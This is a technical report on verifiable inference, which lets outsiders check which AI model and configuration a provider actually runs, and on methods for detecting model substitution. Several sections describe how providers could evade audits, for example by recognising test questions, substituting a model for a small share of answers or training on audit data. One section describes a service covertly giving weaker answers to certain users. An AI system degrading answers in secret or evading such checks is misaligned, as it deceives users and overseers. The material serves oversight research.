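# Proving which AI model ran: verifiable inference, model attestation and tamper-evident logs as evidence across borders

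## What has to be proved, and to whom

Verifiable inference is a set of techniques that let a company or government prove to outsiders which AI model it ran. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. People who use a model over the internet see only the output and have to take the operator's word for how it was produced. Regulators are usually in the same position, especially when the data centre is in another country.

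In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The institute used prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. It could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Both sides sent their material in encrypted form to a sealed part of a processor in Google's cloud, where the test ran. The sealed environment then shut down (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

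The institute therefore has results for the weights that Google loaded on that occasion. The pilot had a different purpose and does not show whether the same model answers people in Singapore who use Google's service today. Google may have since updated the model or changed the software around it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses outside bodies that would check AI products, ties each finding to a specific version and calls for a new review when the developer deploys an update. This rule is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell that an update has happened.

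### The claim and its parts

The regulator would like Google to prove, roughly, that these weights, in this configuration, produced this output from this input at this time. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the output. It includes the number format, the system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's message), the sampling rule the software uses to pick each next word, any filters, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

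| Part of the claim | What the verifier needs | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| These weights | A match with the weights that the evaluator tested | The provider runs a smaller or newer model under the old name |
| In this configuration | The settings and software around the weights | The tested weights run behind a new hidden instruction |
| Produced | A link between the weights and the answer | The right weights sit in memory while another model answers |
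| This output from this input | The exact text the user sent and received | Someone alters the text on its way |
| At this time | A date that the provider cannot choose freely | The provider presents last month's evidence |

The configuration is easy to underrate. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software can change those probabilities before it picks one. Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell the software's influence from that of the weights. Let P(w) be the model's probability for a token w, and let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that gives zero probability to every token that P does. If the software adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the model's score for each token, users receive text drawn exactly from Q. They would receive text with the same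 probabilities from a different model whose unadjusted probabilities are Q.

If a model recommends each of two brands with probability 0.5, software can change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 by adding 0.34 to the first brand's score and subtracting 0.51 from the second's. An auditor who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the software or the weights favour the first brand, however many questions they ask, but an auditor with access to the weights or the code could find out. Camargo presents no evidence that any large provider adjusts scores this way.

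The claim also covers only one answer, but the regulator cares about all the answers that people in its country receive. So it needs evidence for every answer, or for a random sample from a list that it knows to be complete. Even with a perfect proof of the claim, deciding whether the model is safe and its filters fair still takes testing and judgement.

### Prover, verifier and adversary

The prover is the party that runs the model and must show what it ran. The verifier is the party that checks the evidence, and may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another state. Harack (2026) uses the same terms in *AI Verification* for states that have made an agreement about AI and want to check on each other without giving up secrets.

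Many verifiers currently have little to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few are binding, and most often the company being evaluated does the evaluation itself. Two of the binding provisions apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI.

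How strong the evidence has to be depends on who might be cheating. The mildest adversary is a provider that wants to save money. According to Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), it can use other weights, compute at lower precision, or skip some of the operations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a middleman, a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to cut its costs. Because such adversaries weigh the saving against the risk, checking a random share of the answers may deter them if the penalty is large enough.

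An insider or intruder who alters the model has other motives and may accept a much higher risk. The provider is then the victim and has its own reasons to want proof. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype on its production service to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. The prover and verifier in such a scheme belong to the same company, and the evidence has to hold up against someone with legitimate access to part of the system.

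The hardest case is a state that fully controls the building where the model runs. It can open the machines, instruct the staff to lie and spend months on a single attack. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself, although fifteen already have some commercial basis in production use. Harack thinks today's secure chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against the United States or China.

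### Hashes, signatures, commitments, nonces and Merkle trees

All the methods use a handful of cryptographic tools, which a reader can follow without the mathematics underneath.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whether the file is a three-letter word or hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. The hash of "abc", for example, begins with ba7816bf. Changing one letter or one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore compare hashes to learn whether they hold the same file, without showing each other the file. However, different hashes don't show whether two models differ in a single weight or are unrelated.

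A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular private key signed an exact message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which others use for the check. The signer usually signs the message's hash. The signature establishes who vouches for a statement, but a provider can still sign a false one.

A commitment is a published value that fixes some data while keeping them hidden. The simplest way to make one is to hash the data together with a secret random number and publish the result. When the owner later reveals both, anyone can repeat the hash and check that the data have not changed. The random number matters when the data are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could uncover a commitment to "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing the results. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing scheme for commercial language models,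 has the provider publish a hash commitment to its reference model at the start of service while keeping the weights confidential. A full model commitment also covers the deployment configuration. Lim and Yong caution that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the company that runs the model also registers it, someone outside the company therefore has to check that the registered weights are the ones the name is supposed to refer to.

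A nonce is a random value that the verifier chooses for a single use. The prover must include it in its signed reply, so it can't replay an old reply from when the right model was running. Trask and colleagues require a nonce before either side releases its data into the sealed environment.

Fresh randomness also helps a verifier who checks only a few parts of a long computation. The prover must commit to the whole computation before learning which parts the verifier will check. If the prover can work out the selection by itself, it can fake one part, see whether that part is selected, and start again if it is. Lim and Yong measured this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, or 80 attempts a second.

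A Merkle tree is a way to commit to many records with one hash. Suppose a provider has four records, A, B, C and D, each of which describes one answer. Write H for the hash function. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the pair that remains:

```
                  root = H(p, q)
                 /              \
        p = H(a, b)            q = H(c, d)
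         /      \               /      \
   a = H(A)   b = H(B)    c = H(C)   d = H(D)
```

The provider publishes only the root. When an auditor later asks to see record C, the provider hands over C and two hashes, d and p. The auditor computes c from C, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares it with the published one. If the provider has changed even one character of C, the roots differ. The auditor never sees the contents of A, B or D. Four records need two extra hashes, and about a million need only twenty. The tree proves that C was among the records when the provider published the root, but it cannot show that the provider had put every answer into the tree.

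These tools make it possible to state the claim about the model in a form that a machine can check. Camargo proposes a signature over hashes of the weights, the inference policy, the sampler settings and the serving code, together with the time. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI that runs on users' own devices, specifies a certificate for each answer that records the time in milliseconds, the device, the number format, the version of the software that ran the model, and hashes of the query, the response and the weights. Neither list is complete for the regulator's purpose, because Camargo's leaves out the particular question and answer, and the certificate leaves out the system prompt and the sampling rule. A record of the full claim needs the fields of both, along with some reason to believe that they match what the machine did.

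### Four kinds of evidence

Recomputation means running the same input through the model again and comparing the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for selected blocks of a model's layers and compares the outcome with values and hashes that the provider recorded during the original run. The verifier has to trust whoever holds the weights for the second run and decide how much the two results can differ before they count as a mismatch.

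Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. The sealed environment in the Singapore test was a TEE. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded there. The verifier has to trust both that software and the chip's maker, whose keys are the root of trust for the signature. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud operator could cheat only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. Google owned both the model and the cloud in the Singapore test, so the institute relied heavily on the chip makers' independence from Google.

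A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that the committed weights turned this input into this output, without revealing anything else about the weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, is built on such proofs. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not a chip maker. The proofs often cover a copy of the model rewritten in exact whole-number arithmetic, in which case the verifier also needs assurance that the copy behaves like the model users get.

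A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect any later change or deletion, usually because the operator has published the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier has to trust that the entries were true and complete when the prover made them, and that an outsider has kept an earlier root for comparison. Ordinary server logs offer less protection. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* calls them "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it.

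### Why the model version comes first

On 17 May 2026, more than a hundred researchers and engineers met to compare these methods at the AViD (Assurance and Verification of AI Development) workshop. Two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held it alongside a major academic conference on computer security. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proving which version of a model is running as "technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful".

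Part of the reason is the regulator's problem from Singapore. An auditor with such a proof could tell whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. Developers also have their own motive, since the same proof guards against insiders and against tampering in deployment. That makes this goal unusual among proposals for overseeing AI, most of which would burden a company for someone else's benefit. The question is also narrow, because it concerns a model that already exists and a computation that has just taken place. Proof about training, such as how much computation a developer used, would have to cover a much longer history, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* report leaves that to future research.

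"Tractable" is the organisers' judgement, and their survey lists serious obstacles. Current TEEs are generally unsuited to the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Zero-knowledge proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference they prove, although the gap has narrowed in the last two years. With recomputation, an honest provider may fail an exact comparison, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result. Anthropic's prototype, five months later, lends the judgement some support, at least for checks inside a company.

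The report is more cautious about states. It says attestations from hardware inside an adversary's own data centre would probably not be enough on their own, and suggests adding sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power consumption. These sensors give a much coarser picture of what the machines are doing, but they also reveal fewer secrets, which is an advantage between rivals.

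## Fixing the identity of a model version

Proving that a particular model version ran requires a fixed reference to compare it with, and the names companies give their models don't provide one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites this case in a study of nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine use dated or numbered names, and seven publish safety scores, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report.

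Even a dated model name may not identify exactly what ran. Some of OpenAI's services return a code with each reply that is supposed to identify the server setup behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt repeatedly for two months and collected 69,600 codes for six model names. The most stable of the six, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, should mean one fixed version but came with 37 different codes. OpenAI does not explain what the codes mean, so the weights may never have changed. But something behind the name did, so anyone writing a model commitment has to decide which changes count.

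### What the commitment should cover

The narrowest commitment covers the weight files alone. The provider could then alter everything else about the service without breaking it.

| Part left out | What the provider could change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Number format | Round the weights after loading them, or compute at lower precision to save money |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) | Retrain the model's behaviour while the original files stay the same |
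| System prompt | Add a hidden instruction, or tell the model to reason less |
| Sampling rule | Shift the odds of each next word, as in Camargo's example of the two brands |
| Filters | Drop a filter that was on during testing, or block a new topic |
| Routing | Send some requests to a cheaper model |
| Agent software | Give the model new tools, other sources to search or a smaller computing budget |

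Filters can matter as much as a change of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. In tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. A commitment to the weights alone could not distinguish the two products.

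Several proposals therefore commit to more. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model together with its adapter, and checks the system prompt against a commitment published by the prompt's owner. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposed proof system for commercial model services, commits to the weights as deployed, the number formats, the software that splits text into tokens, the templates for hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stopping rule. Templates are needed because the full prompt may differ between requests.

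Song also commits to how much rounding error each type of operation may introduce, which is one way to handle the changing server codes. If the commitment named the exact machine and software, routine maintenance would create a new version every day. With a limit on the error, the provider can move a request to another machine and still be running the committed version. Song leaves out separate models such as external classifiers, which would need their own commitments. A service like Fable 5 would need commitments for Fable, Opus 4.8 and the filters, along with the rule that connects them.

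A commitment that covers many parts of a system changes often, and a single hash of everything would not show whether the provider had replaced the weights or just fixed a typo in the prompt. It therefore makes sense to hash each part separately and join the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that the provider still publishes one value but can show an auditor which part changed.

### Open and closed weights

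An ordinary hash is enough to identify a model version whose weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the files can compute the hash, test the model and publish results for exactly that version.

Nobody can recover closed weights from a plain hash, but anyone with a leaked copy could use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. The hash would also reveal when two products share the same weights. The smaller parts of the configuration are more exposed because people can guess their contents and check them against a hash. Only a few number formats are common, and a user who has extracted the system prompt from a model could check whether the wording is exact.

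The secret random number in a commitment keeps the commitment from revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, call this property hiding. They also require a commitment to be binding, which means the provider cannot in practice open it to two different models.

Outsiders can't recompute a hiding commitment, so they can't tell whether the provider committed to the model that the evaluator tested or to another one. Proof systems may simply assume that the commitment to the weights was computed correctly, as the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does. An auditor with access to the weights can check the commitment, or a TEE can run the test and compute the commitment in the same session. Once the commitment is linked to the tested model, the provider may be able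 to use it for many proofs, and Song's design sets no limit on their number.

### Signing and registering a version

Tools already exist for signing models that people download. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, describes the procedure. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It can also compute a root hash, so other documents can refer to the whole model by one value. It then signs the manifest. Users check the signature, hash their own copies of the files and compare the hashes with those in the manifest. Because one signature covers the whole list, the check fails if someone pairs genuine weights with an altered settings file.

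The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published software for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works with models of any format or size. Publishers can sign with their own long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can sign malicious models with it. The software also supports Sigstore, a signing service that issues certificates that soon expire. In the commands given in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user states whose signature to expect, and the software checks the model against that identity. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue.

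A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, since an insider could tamper with the model before its release. But people who use a model over the internet have no files to hash. They can use the signed manifest only as a reference, and need one of the other methods to learn what the server ran.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, names each version by a hash of its contents, and customers can keep requesting an old version by its hash. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or the nine developers they studied. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request.

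A signed commitment needs a date to become a registry entry. The registry's operator or a public log should supply the date so that the provider cannot backdate the entry.

### Linking test results to a version

The entry also needs test results from a report that names the commitment. The GPT-5 safety report gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell which dated version the scores came from. Anthropic names fixed versions, but some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, so not all of them describe the released model. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later recover the system it was about, though the claim may still be true of whatever the evaluator tested.

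*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to prove that test results came from a particular closed model. The model's owner first confirms that the TEE is running the published CACTEE software, then uploads the model and a test program whose code is public. The software hashes both, runs the test without network access and hashes the results. It signs all the hashes with a key created inside the TEE and attaches the hardware's attestation, which links the key to the software. A buyer or regulator can check the resulting certificate later, even after the TEE has shut down, without seeing the model.

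In one trial, CACTEE took about 65 minutes to test a model with 135 million weights on a set of hard science questions, and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. The software can use NVIDIA's H100, a powerful graphics processor, but no published trial used a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. CACTEE assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware and that the model's owner does not collude with the company running the service. Its certificates list plain hashes of the files, so someone could use them to confirm that a leaked copy is genuine.

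A certificate also doesn't stop the owner from certifying one model and serving another. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which also runs safety tests in a TEE, puts the results in a public registry so that users can verify that they are using a model that passed. This works only if the service can show each user the same commitment.

### One model in the registry

Suppose a company called Heron registers a model in March, switches to a smaller copy in May and rewrites the system prompt in July. The hashes are shortened, and everything not shown stays the same.

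```
Entry   Date      Weights   Format   System prompt   Test report
1       1 March   3f9a...   16-bit   71c0...         R1
2       10 May    b204...   4-bit    71c0...         R2
3       2 July    b204...   4-bit    e85d...         ?
```

In March the question is whether the evaluator tested what Heron released, and the evaluator can answer this by comparing the hashes in report R1 with those in the entry. If Heron switched off its filters to let the evaluator measure the model's full abilities, R1 should list that configuration too.

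In May Heron quantises the model, rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable, but Heron should not keep R1 for it, because its safety may have changed. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that nine of 51 combinations of model and number format kept or improved the quality of their text but refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the original.

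Quantization can also make a model comply less often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama-3.2-3B with prompts written to get around its refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%, while a copy in another 4-bit format behaved like the original. Both studies used small models, but Heron still can't predict from them how its own copy will behave, so the evaluator has to repeat the safety tests and write R2.

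Heron might offer a proof that the copy is very close to the original. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that an updated model differs from a committed one by no more than a stated limit. Kaya's results suggest that limiting the size of the difference would not be enough. Random changes as large as the rounding error had almost no effect on average, but the actual rounding error changed how often the models complied.

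In July the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes. Tests of what the bare model can do still apply, but tests of how the service treats its users may not. For example, Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Another change to that prompt could bring the problem back.

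At present, the provider mostly decides whether R2 still holds, because laws and codes refer to "substantial" or "material" changes but rarely specify how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall would make the provider's duty depend on what has changed. A provider that changes a prompt, filter or routing rule would have to disclose this within a fixed time. If the model's answers to a large set of standard prompts drift past a threshold, the provider would have to update its documentation. A new dangerous capability, or a large change in what the model refuses, would require a full new evaluation.

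Under these rules, Heron would have to disclose entry 3 regardless of the new prompt's effect. A standard test would decide whether R2 stands, but regulators would still have to choose the thresholds. Providers could tune their models to the test, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or keeping some of them secret.

### Hidden changes at inference time

The registry depends on Heron reporting its new prompt. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, is about changes that a provider keeps secret. It takes its example from Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. The system card disclosed that the service looked for requests about developing advanced language models and deliberately gave weaker answers to them. It could do this by altering the prompt, adding an adapter or using steering vectors, which change the model's internal state while it runs.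 Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the card's original statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and that within a day it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to the announcement Willison quotes, users would see a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place.

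Forethought points out that under Anthropic's published principles for training Claude, the model should be open about it when it holds back help. The service around the model held back help without telling users when it did so. A provider could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on one sensitive topic, or to make it favour a government when talking to members of one political party. The provider could switch such a rule on and off quickly, and governments might press it to do so. Anthropic disclosed its safeguard, though only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, so the case shows that hidden changes are feasible but not that companies make them in secret.

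Outside testing would probably miss a change like this. If it affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor who sends 1,000 typical requests has a 74% chance that none of them will trigger it. Even if one did, the auditor would see only a mediocre answer.

A proof about the weights alone would not detect altered prompts or steering vectors, since these leave the weights unchanged. The commitment also has to include the classifier that selects requests and every change it can trigger. Even then, a hiding commitment keeps the rule secret, so a provider could prove that it followed its committed configuration exactly, even if that configuration included a rule to give certain people worse answers. Someone independent has to read the configuration to check for such rules.

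Forethought first proposes that companies pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed rules that apply only in certain cases. Disclosures would have to be prominent, and employees could blow the whistle if a company broke the pledge. Companies would also publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service, not just the model, should behave. Forethought calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace them later. A system spec would make that verification easier, because an auditor could compare it with the committed configuration.

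Anthropic recorded in the system card's change log that it had replaced the safeguard. The card's introduction now describes the new version, but a section on the model's welfare still refers to the old one. A registry would keep both configurations as separate, dated entries.

### A registered model can still be unsafe

A provider can follow every step of this procedure with a harmful model. The commitment, signature and proofs would all be valid and would show that users are getting that model.

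Luck and colleagues show how a provider can get a poor model through an audit. In the schemes they attack, the provider sees the test data, commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that the model meets the standard. Further proofs show that users get the same model. A provider who knows the test data can design its training data around them. One model built this way scored over 99% on the audit but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. Of nine published schemes, six were at least partly open to the attack, although their cryptography was sound.

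The defence is to test with data that the provider has not seen and could not have trained on. The provider must therefore commit to the model in the registry before seeing the test questions, and the independent date on the entry lets a regulator check that it did. Each new version needs fresh questions, since the provider may have learned the old ones during the last audit.

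## Checking outputs by recomputation and statistical tests

A registry entry records which model a provider should be running. Without the provider's help, a verifier can still send the service questions and compare its answers with those of a reference copy of that model. If the provider cooperates, the verifier can also recompute individual answers from the provider's records.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

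A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can have many answers and one answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a few hundred answers at once. The auditor sends 25 prompts about ten times each to the service, and does the same with a reference copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then calculates

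```
D =   average k between two answers from the service
    + average k between two answers from the reference
    - 2 × average k between one answer from each
```

If the same model wrote all the answers, D is close to zero. To learn how large D can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. The auditor flags the service if the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

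In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 that supposedly ran Meta's open Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by more than a completely different model's would have. The test does not show whether the cause is a cheaper model, a watermark or a mistake in the serving software.

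Substitution is a particular concern with resellers, many of whom serve countries where the official services are not available, such as China, Russia and Iran. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three resellers and tested them with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model prepared questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 tests, the match was not the model the reseller had advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

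A mismatch is weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem. In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, which a seller is unlikely to substitute to save money. LLMmap also identified the model at all three resellers as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through the official service. When Zhang and colleagues tested services whose models they knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

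Larger businesses have similar problems. Lin, Wan and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account, in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). They trained a classifier on answers from the official services and used it on 275 answers per model from each gateway. It correctly identified 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it labelled between 13% and 97% of the answers as GPT-5. One gateway's share was 71%, which could mean that it sends some requests to another model, or that its settings slightly change every answer.

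Only the developer has a reference copy of a closed model, but an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask for simple choices, such as a letter, a number or a colour, because models have stable preferences even when told to choose at random. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, then compares how often each option appears with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. For the four models whose costs the researchers examined, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller had replaced the model completely.

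Comparing outputs with those of the official service can expose a dishonest middleman, but it relies on the official service being honest. A regulator who suspects the developer itself of changing a closed model has no independent reference to compare it with.

### Why low rates of substitution escape

A provider can make detection much harder by replacing only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, model equality testing flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service.

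Substitution is also harder to detect because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. To avoid falsely accusing them, an auditor has to tolerate these differences, so a small amount of substitution can go undetected. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted two older tests to allow for this variety, and neither ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

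Their own test looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It needs the model's weights, which give the probability q of each token in an answer. The surprise of a token is s = −log q. From the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, the auditor also knows the surprise to expect on average at that position, H, and its variance, v. Each answer then gets a score:

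```
z = sum of (s - H) over all tokens / square root of the sum of v
```

A typical answer scores near zero. Since a different temperature shifts all the scores together, the auditor first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance around zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit on this count comes from running the real model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and in the main experiments it was five to eight answers out of 200.

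With 200 requests, the chance of catching a provider that claims to run Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B depends heavily on the substitute:

| What the provider substitutes | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative, short answers | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
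| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The old release was easier to catch in long answers when another company served it. In that case, the test detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. Across 26 ordinary honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

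The auditor is less likely to detect replacements at lower rates. If the provider replaces 1% of its answers, 200 requests will return about two replacements. Even if both score above 3, they will usually stay within a limit that allows for five or more unusual answers. At a rate of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 answers is a replacement. Sending more requests helps, but it also brings in more unusual answers from the real model.

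The test is also poorly suited to the registry. It flagged at most 1.3% of short-answer audits of services known to use 4-bit weights, so it would probably have missed Heron's switch in May. A service that ran the right model but added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

A provider can also try to recognise the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that keeps a list of well-known test questions and answers those with the real model and everything else with the cheap one. Asking the same odd question 50 times is conspicuous too. *API-TAIL* reduces this risk by sending ordinary requests, each only once. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, and Cai and colleagues found these much more informative than text alone. But a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop returning them.

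### Why the same input can give different tokens

With the provider's cooperation and a copy of the weights, a verifier could do a simpler check by running the model on the same input and comparing the answers. Software can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small open models and 100 questions, but the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text generated on the researchers' own machines.

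The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at each step, and the order of the additions can vary.

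Batching is one reason for this. A busy server processes several users' requests together, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the same question can give slightly different numbers as the server's load changes. Using different processors or software versions, or dividing the model among processors differently, can also change the numbers slightly.

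Usually the differences are too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers may then have little in common. Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. When two experts have nearly the same score, rounding can change which one the router selects, and the numbers that follow may change by much more than a rounding error.

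Recomputation can keep these differences from spreading. The verifier feeds the question and the provider's complete answer into the model instead of generating a new answer. To check token 500, the verifier has the model read the provider's own first 499 tokens, so an early near-tie between two tokens doesn't affect the later checks. This is also much faster than the original run, because a model has to write its tokens one after another but can read a finished text in a single pass.

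### Fingerprints of a model's activations

The verifier still needs something to compare. Each layer of a running model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the weights and on all the text the model has processed so far. Storing all of them is impractical. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the last layer's activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 long requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

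TOPLOC stores a small fingerprint instead. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It stores their positions and values as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all the points. The polynomial takes 256 bytes, and a number needed to decode it takes two more. At 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the 6.7 terabytes shrink to about 3.3 gigabytes.

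The verifier runs the text through the model once, finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. In the experiments, honest runs on different processors and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125.

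Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the limits after looking at the errors in these same experiments, so new hardware or unusual requests could produce worse results. Users might also search for inputs that cause unusually large rounding errors, making an honest provider fail the check. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small enough that a verifier might need the same hardware and software as the provider to tell them apart. Slight retraining or a minor change to the prompt is even harder to detect.

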